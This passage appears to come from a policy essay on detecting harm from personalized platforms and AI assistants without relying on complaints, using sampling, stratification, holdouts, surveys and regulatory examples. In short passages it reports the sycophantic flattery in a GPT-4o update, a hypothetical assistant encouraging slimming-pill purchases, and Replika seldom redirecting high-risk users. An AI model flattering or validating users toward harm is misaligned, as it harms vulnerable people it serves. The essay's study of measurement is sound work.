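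Dividing incidents by usage doesn't solve the problem. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, built an index of incidents from AIID entries, lawsuits and companies' enforcement figures. Between 2023 and 2025 it rose nearly fourfold, while an index of usage rose about nineteenfold. The ratio fell by 80%, which the report treats as tentative evidence that AI is becoming more reliable. But this ratio is the product of two others:

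$$\frac{\text{recorded incidents}}{\text{use}} = \frac{\text{harms}}{\text{use}} \times \frac{\text{recorded incidents}}{\text{harms}}$$

If the share of harms that anyone recorded also fell by 80%, AI did not become more reliable. That is possible, since journalists can't write nineteen times as many stories, and a chatbot error that made the news in 2023 may not be news in 2025. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater media attention. They tested their result by leaving out one or two data sources at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The result therefore doesn't depend on a particular source, but this test can't detect a decline in reporting across most sources at once.

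### Finding over-harmed groups from reports

Dai and colleagues' method tries to learn something from reports without knowing the total number of harms. It needs individual reports about one specific system, such as a vaccine or a lender, so catalogs like the AIID won't do. For each group of people, the method compares the group's share of reports with its share of everyone who used the system. It flags group $G$ when

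$$\mu_G > \beta\,\mu_G^0$$

where $\mu_G$ is the group's share of reports, $\mu_G^0$ is its share of users, and $\beta$ is a threshold such as 2.

The test runs as reports arrive, so it has to avoid raising a false alarm just because it checks often. One version works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from a given group. If the group's share of reports is at or below the threshold, the gambler can't expect to make money. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group when the gambler reaches $290.

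Dai and colleagues ran this version on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With a threshold of 2, it would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. Someone would have had to suspect myocarditis before running the test, and doctors had raised that suspicion in case studies published early in the year.

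In a second example, the researchers used real mortgage data but simulated the reports. They studied about 183,000 applicants whom three large US lenders had turned down, and counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They divided the applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and tried three assumptions about who would report. On average, the first group that the betting version flagged had suffered harmful refusals at 1.65 to 1.98 times the overall rate. A faster version was less reliable, and in one setting it flagged groups whose rate was only 5% above average.

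One of the three assumptions was that only 10% of applicants with healthy finances would report a refusal, compared with 90% of those in the worst financial position. The betting version still worked, even though the harmed people were the least likely to report. But the simulation applied the same reporting rule to every group, and the method works less well when the most harmed group is the least likely to report.

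Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users, a tenth of them receptive to a certain kind of harmful answer, and only harmed users report.

| | Receptive users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Harmed | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Share of harmed users who report | 1% | 10% |
| Reports | 20 | 180 |
| Share of all users | 10% | 90% |
| Share of all reports | 10% | 90% |

Receptive users suffer harm at ten times the rate of everyone else, but their share of reports equals their share of users, so the test doesn't flag them. A million more reports in the same proportions wouldn't change that. If only 0.5% of the harmed receptive users reported, the group would make up 5% of reports and look safer than average.

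This is consistent with the researchers' proof, which concerns groups that the test flags. If the test doesn't flag a group, its members may be safe, or they may be harmed but not report it. Outsiders would also struggle to apply the test to receptive users, because only the company knows how many there are.

Vaccine reporting depends less on complaints because US health professionals must report certain reactions whether or not the patient complains. Similar duties for AI are narrow. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, the EU required providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, under a definition that leaves out many harms most people would call serious. California's law covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a few leading developers. Both sets of rules would probably exclude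 a case in which an assistant encourages one woman to buy slimming pills.

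## Finding harm without waiting for complaints

Without relying on user reports, a company can estimate how often people see harmful content by checking a random sample of what they saw. Facebook (2019) compares the method to testing air for pollutants. Reviewers label the sampled views, and the share that broke the rules is the estimated prevalence. A post that a million people see is a million times as likely to enter the sample as one that a single person sees. The estimate includes content that no software detected and no user reported.

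In the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook, up from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Google's *Transparency Report* estimates that rule-breaking videos, excluding spam, received 0.08–0.09% of views on YouTube at the end of 2024, down from 0.63–0.72% seven years earlier. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found that Snap was the only other platform that published prevalence figures.

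Platforms more often publicize the share of removed content that they found before anyone reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, this share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the figure doesn't measure what the company misses. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that, of the scam ads it removed in 2025, it took down 92% before anyone reported them. Targeting that kept scam ads away from people who would report them would raise that percentage even if Meta's detection hadn't improved.

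Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, samples views every day to measure the prevalence of content that violates its policies. Its engineers report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. One of their reasons for not relying on reports is that some users don't report content they seek out. This supports the premise that receptive people complain less. However, the engineers don't give the size of the correlation, and it could also be weak because reports of rare violations are few and erratic.

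### What a sample costs and how it goes wrong

Violations are rare, so most items in a simple random sample are harmless, and reviewing them is expensive. Pinterest therefore favors items that have many views or that its safety software rates as risky, then corrects for this in the result by counting an item that was ten times as likely to be sampled a tenth as much. According to a later version of the paper, weighting by risk as well as views multiplies the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11. Language models do most of the labeling, which costs about 95% less than human review. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each type of violation, Pinterest can detect changes of roughly 5% to 6.5% in prevalence.

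A platform that knows how often its reviewers raise false alarms can correct for them. If reviewers flag a share $\theta_L$ of views, catch a share $r$ of the harmful ones and wrongly flag a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the true prevalence is

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose a labeling process flags 0.2% of views, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging one harmless view in 1,000. Correcting for these errors gives a true prevalence of about 0.11%, which means about half of the flagged views were harmless. Pinterest applies this correction only when false alarms are common enough to matter. Otherwise, it has people check a random sample of each day's labels.

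Measured prevalence can also change when people's exposure hasn't. Nudity on Instagram appeared to increase in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers. YouTube's figure rose slightly in 2025 after it tightened its gambling rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

Prevalence is an average, which is a more serious problem for detecting targeted harm. After Meta scaled back its proactive enforcement in 2025, bullying and harassment rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. In a count of comments aimed at US lawmakers, however, bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. The two figures measure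 different things, but they show how a large increase for a few people can barely affect the average.

### When the harm affects only 2% of users

Suppose a chat assistant has 100 million conversations a week and gives harmful answers only to a group that accounts for 2% of its users and 2% of its conversations. If one in 100 of the group's conversations is harmful, that makes 20,000 harmful conversations a week. Suppose also that a reviewer catches every harmful conversation in a sample but wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones. The table compares two samples of the same size: a simple random sample and a stratified sample, which takes a set number of conversations from each group.

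| Expected result | 10,000 at random | 5,000 from the group and 5,000 from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from the group | 200 | 5,000 |
| Harmful conversations found | 2 | 50 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 |
| Total flagged | 12 | 60 |
| Total flagged if the harm doubles | 14 | 110 |

With the random sample, the company would see about 12 flagged conversations, mostly false alarms, and couldn't distinguish a doubling of the harm from chance. The stratified sample would produce about 55 flagged conversations from the group and 5 from everyone else, enough to make a doubling obvious. A simple random sample would need 250,000 conversations to include 5,000 from the group. To estimate overall prevalence from the stratified sample, the company weights the group's rate by 2% and everyone else's by 98%.

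This works only if the company samples the right group. If the harm falls on lonely people and the company divides users by country, each country's sample will have the same problem as the original one. The personalization system may already have better information for dividing users. An ad platform that predicts who will click on a slimming-pill ad could sample equal numbers of views from people with high, medium and low predicted chances of clicking, and a chat company could separately sample users whose stored notes mention an illness or a bereavement.

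Pinterest's method doesn't do this, because its risk scores describe the item rather than the person who sees it. Its engineers also leave to future work a measure they call user reach, the share of users who saw at least one violation in a day. A prevalence of 0.1% could mean that one in every 1,000 items each person sees is harmful, or that for 1% of people it is one in ten and the rest see none. To tell these apart, a platform has to sample users first and then check many of each person's views. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls on platforms to measure how much their recommender systems harm at-risk groups and to publish the totals.

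### Classifying conversation logs

Chat companies can have a language model grade large numbers of stored conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) recommends scoring only the assistant's responses, to keep the focus on what the assistant did and limit the use of users' messages. But *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) judges each response against what the user had just written, because validation can help in an ordinary conversation and do harm in a dangerous one. For example, "You should be proud of your discipline" is a fine response to someone who has trained for a marathon, but it could harm someone who hasn't eaten for three days. Grading responses alone protects privacy better, but it will miss some that are harmful only to the person who received them.

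*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* also suggests testing a classifier on synthetic conversations and outside datasets so that staff don't have to read users' chats routinely, but warns that the classifier's probabilities may not be accurate for real conversations. If only half the conversations the classifier rates as 90% likely to be harmful turn out to be harmful, a company that never checks real conversations won't find out.

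Even a perfect classifier of chat logs can detect only what is in the chat, so it can flag a warm answer about slimming pills but can't detect liver damage the pills cause if the user never mentions it.

### Test accounts and donated data

Regulators, like researchers, can use test accounts. The ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, used five browser profiles, two of them simulating children, to monitor ads for three months on 55 websites and 20 YouTube channels popular with under-18s. According to ASA and CAP's *2024 Annual Report*, 133 of the 82,657 ads served were age-restricted ads wrongly aimed at a child or neutral profile, and 50 of those went to a child profile. Six of the 12 advertisers behind those 50 ads were promoting gambling. Test accounts are useful here because a child who sees a betting ad is unlikely to complain to a regulator.

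The same approach works for chatbots. The persona study used fictional users who described high-risk problems to Replika, a companion app. Replika redirected the conversation in only 3.3% of its responses and refused or set a boundary in 1.4%.

Test accounts are inexpensive, but they lack a real user's history. They also can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many real people resemble each invented user. If a test account set up to look like a problem gambler's gets 30 betting ads, the number of real gamblers getting the same treatment could be 100 or a million.

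Data donation lets researchers study people's real histories, such as the ads collected by the Australian Ad Observatory's browser extension, but the donors may be unusual. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analyzed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations for risks to health privacy. About 43% of the users were in India and 37% were aged 18 to 24. Researchers can partly correct for age and country by giving more weight to under-represented groups. Weighting can't correct for willingness to share, and people who are ashamed of a conversation, or who think the assistant has told them a secret, may be the least willing to donate it.

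### Holding back personalization

None of these methods can show that personalization caused the harm. To find out whether it did, a company can keep a randomly chosen holdout group on a version without personalization. The holdout group in Instagram's survey of bad experiences went without recent well-being features, not personalization. Kalra's experiment in India is closer to this design because it gave 2 million people random posts.

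An experiment of this kind could test the claim that personalization hides harm from oversight that relies on complaints. Researchers would review a random sample of views from each group to estimate harms, then divide each group's complaints by its estimated harms. In the slimming-pill example, complaints per harm are 24% with poor targeting and 1.5% with good targeting. If the experiment found no such gap on a real platform, the claim would be wrong for that platform, at least for the type of harm studied.

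A holdout experiment, like a sample, needs to include enough of the people personalization is most likely to harm. Suppose 5% of users suffer some harm without personalization, and personalization raises this to 15% among the most receptive 2% but doesn't affect anyone else. The overall rate rises from 5% to 5.2%. The experiment would need about 190,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With only people from the receptive 2%, it would need about 140 in each group.

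The drawback for the platform is mainly lost engagement, because people use a feed less when it is less personalized. This also complicates the comparison, since people who leave may suffer harm elsewhere. But a different feed needn't be less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment on the social network Bluesky in which one feed limited the influence of a small number of extreme users. People with this feed saw less toxic content than those with an engagement-based feed, and after the election they reported enjoying Bluesky more. The experiment lasted only two months, on a network whose users lean left, and it compared two ways of ranking posts, not a personalized feed with an unpersonalized one.

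Two months may also be too short to detect harms that develop slowly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms run holdouts continuously for 12 months or longer, publish the combined results, and have an independent auditor check them.

### Asking again weeks later

A person who welcomes an answer today may regret it next month, so another method is to sample exposures at random and question the people involved several weeks later. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends outside surveys of regret and loss of self-control to check whether a platform serves people's long-term preferences.

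YouTube has asked such questions. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) cites internal YouTube documents that came out in US lawsuits. About 13% of users aged 18 to 24, some 36 million people, said they had regretted how long they stayed on YouTube in the past week. Another 20% said it had interfered with work, school or homework. Someone who regretted an evening spent on videos they enjoyed would have had nothing to report, so complaints would rarely reveal these problems.

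Asking people about events, unlike asking about regret, can reveal harm they haven't recognized. A survey could ask whether they have stopped taking a medicine, spent money on a treatment or broken off contact with a relative, without asking whether they blame the assistant. If these events are more common among people with a personalized assistant than in a holdout group, the difference may indicate harm. But people who have left the service or become seriously ill may not answer, and some will resent the questions.

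### How the UK's advertising regulator changed

The ASA has shifted resources from handling complaints to proactive work. In 2012 it spent 5% of its resources on proactive work and 67% on complaints casework. By the end of 2025, these figures were 45% and 38%, according to ASA and CAP. The ASA also reports a figure of 61% for 2025, but that includes preventative work, which presumably covers advice to advertisers.

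The ASA's monitoring system collects ads from social media, search results and websites. Software picks out those likely to break a particular rule, and ASA experts review them and decide what to do. The system processed 28 million ads in 2024, up from 3 million in 2023. In 2024 the ASA and the committee that writes its code had 33,903 ads amended or withdrawn, 94% of which were found through monitoring.

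That success was mostly with ads for prescription-only medicines, which made up about 93% of the total. Only 2,475 of the 33,903 ads were for anything else, according to ASA's *Performance against our 2024 objectives*. The 94% is also a poor measure of how well monitoring found those other ads. Complaints accounted for the remaining 6%, or about 2,000 ads. Monitoring could have found as few as a fifth of the 2,475, if they included all the ads found through complaints, or as many as all of them, if they included none.

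In 2025 the system scanned twice as many ads, but the number amended or withdrawn fell by a third to 22,383. ASA figures show that 98% of these, all but 399, were for prescription medicines. Those ads probably dominate partly because the rule is simple. UK advertisers may not promote prescription-only medicines to the public, so software can look for product names and phrases such as "weight-loss injections". Ads that are misleading only in context are much harder to detect.

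Most of these ads were not targeted at anyone, either. In the first half of 2025, only 16% of the ads amended or withdrawn were paid, according to the ASA's *Mid-year report 2025*. The other 84% were unpaid, a category that in 2024 consisted mostly of claims on companies' own websites and social media accounts, where anyone could see them. Targeted ads may therefore still escape the ASA's monitoring, but the low share could also mean that paid ads break the rules less often, for example because platforms screen them.

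The ASA has some evidence that paid alcohol ads comply with its rules. In early 2025 it collected nearly 6,000 paid alcohol-related ads, all that its system could capture, and checked them against every alcohol rule. About 96% appeared to comply, but 48% of the ads for alcohol-free drinks raised possible problems, often because they didn't state the alcohol content clearly. The ASA notes that this kind of review can find problems that may not trigger complaints. However, the review counted each ad once, regardless of how many people saw it, and left out ads the system couldn't capture. The ASA gained automated access to Meta's and Google's ad libraries in 2025, which should help, though Meta has shown that it can make a library look cleaner than people's feeds.

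### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to do more than handle complaints. Every year they must assess four kinds of risk: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on elections and public security, and effects on health and minors. They must consider how their recommender and advertising systems contribute to these risks, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps to reduce them. The European Commission can investigate, and in March 2026 it opened proceedings against Snap over the safety of children.

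So far the assessments show little about whether these steps work. Chapman and Steinberg compared Snap's and YouTube's 2025 assessments with internal documents from US lawsuits. YouTube listed break and bedtime reminders among its safeguards, but an internal discussion of teenagers' well-being included the statement "We don't know if our break and bedtime reminders 'work'". Snap listed its parental controls but not how many people used them, and plaintiffs say that less than 0.33% of its teenage users were enrolled. The companies had the data and staff to do better. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which looked at risks to elections and civic debate, also found no substantive progress between the first and second rounds of assessments.

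The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to request platforms' internal data for studying these risks. A researcher could in principle ask for the stratified sample that a company hasn't taken. Platforms must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, but comparing its users with everyone else can't replace a holdout, because people who turn off personalization probably differ from those who leave it on.

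The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, of content harmful to children. The children's assessment must consider how algorithms affect what children see and whether some groups of children face greater risks. That comes close to requiring an analysis by user group, though the Act doesn't call for a random sample. Since 2025, ministers have been able to make rules giving researchers access to data.

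The rules for chatbots are less demanding. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. As enacted, it also requires them to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number depends on what the chatbot detects, so the operator of a chatbot that never recognized a crisis would report zero. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, explains how existing law applies to advertising in chatbots, including profiling and inferences about users. These duties protect people's data and choices, but they don't require a company to measure how many people its answers harm.

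### Privacy and contented users

Looking for harm in private conversations is itself intrusive. Removing names isn't enough to prevent this, because a language model can predict personal traits from anonymized chats, as *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) explains. Stratified sampling adds to the intrusion, since a company has to sort people by vulnerability before it can check whether it is harming vulnerable people. The resulting list would also be valuable to sellers who want to target those people, such as companies selling slimming pills.

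This objection justifies restricting the data, but it is a weak reason not to measure when the company already uses the same information to personalize. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* recommends encrypting the results, limiting access to them and deleting them when they are no longer needed. An overseer needs only the totals for each group. The objection is stronger for a service that stores nothing about its users, because the service would have to start collecting sensitive data to measure.

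Another objection is that reviewers can count only what somebody has defined, which leaves out comments like the one that upset Béjar's daughter. Pinterest's engineers found that the items their software wrongly flagged were rarely harmless and were mostly borderline, close to what the rules prohibit. They still count these as errors because the measure has to match the written policy. Counting borderline items separately would preserve some of this information, but reviewers would disagree more about which items qualify.

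Paternalism is the hardest objection. If a man enjoys violent videos and says they do him no harm, it isn't obvious why a reviewer should overrule him. One answer, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* (2025), is to judge feeds by people's considered, forward-looking preferences rather than by their clicks. If someone watches until 2 a.m. and later wishes they had gone to bed, a reviewer who counts that as harm is applying the viewer's own standard. But this doesn't help with people who remain content. The argument for overruling them is much stronger when the harm is a matter of fact, such as liver damage from a pill, than when it is a matter of taste.

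Measuring harm also doesn't have to lead to removal. Pinterest uses these labels only for its statistics, not to take action against anyone. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a tool that warns users and leaves the decision to them. A second language model identifies a possible harm in the conversation, rates the risk as low or high, and highlights the relevant passages. The woman asking about slimming pills could read the warning and still buy them. She might also realize for the first time that she has something to complain about.

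### Why complaints are still needed

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, such as the flattery in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. A random sample of the model's answers might have included hundreds of flattering ones, but a reviewer checking only for violence and fraud would not have flagged them.

Reports also help Meta find bullying, which the company says software has trouble recognizing because it is so personal. A prevalence estimate also doesn't help individual victims. If a scammer steals someone's account, she needs a person to read her complaint and give the account back, however rare such thefts are.

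Complaints also serve a democratic purpose, because they let the public challenge a regulator's idea of what matters. Australia's advertising regulator, Ad Standards, still works largely from complaints. It received 3,400 in the first half of 2026, up 10%, and its panel found that 56 of the 168 ads it considered broke the rules, according to AdNews' *Australians made more than 3,400 complaints about ads* (2026). Its director said the number of complaints reflected how much Australians cared about advertising. The head of the ASA, which has gone much further with monitoring, still calls complaints casework "vital" and warns against cutting it too far or too fast.

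Platforms could handle complaints much better. KPMG, a consultancy, reviewed audits under the EU's Digital Services Act and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, and that complaint handling was among the worst areas.

Sampling can also make complaint counts more informative. If a review of random exposures finds that the slimming-pill ad harms 16.4% of the people who see it, and a million exposures produce 2,400 complaints, each complaint corresponds to about 68 harms. The regulator can then use complaint counts to roughly estimate harm between reviews. It would have to repeat the review whenever the platform changed its targeting, because each complaint might then correspond to four harms or to 200.
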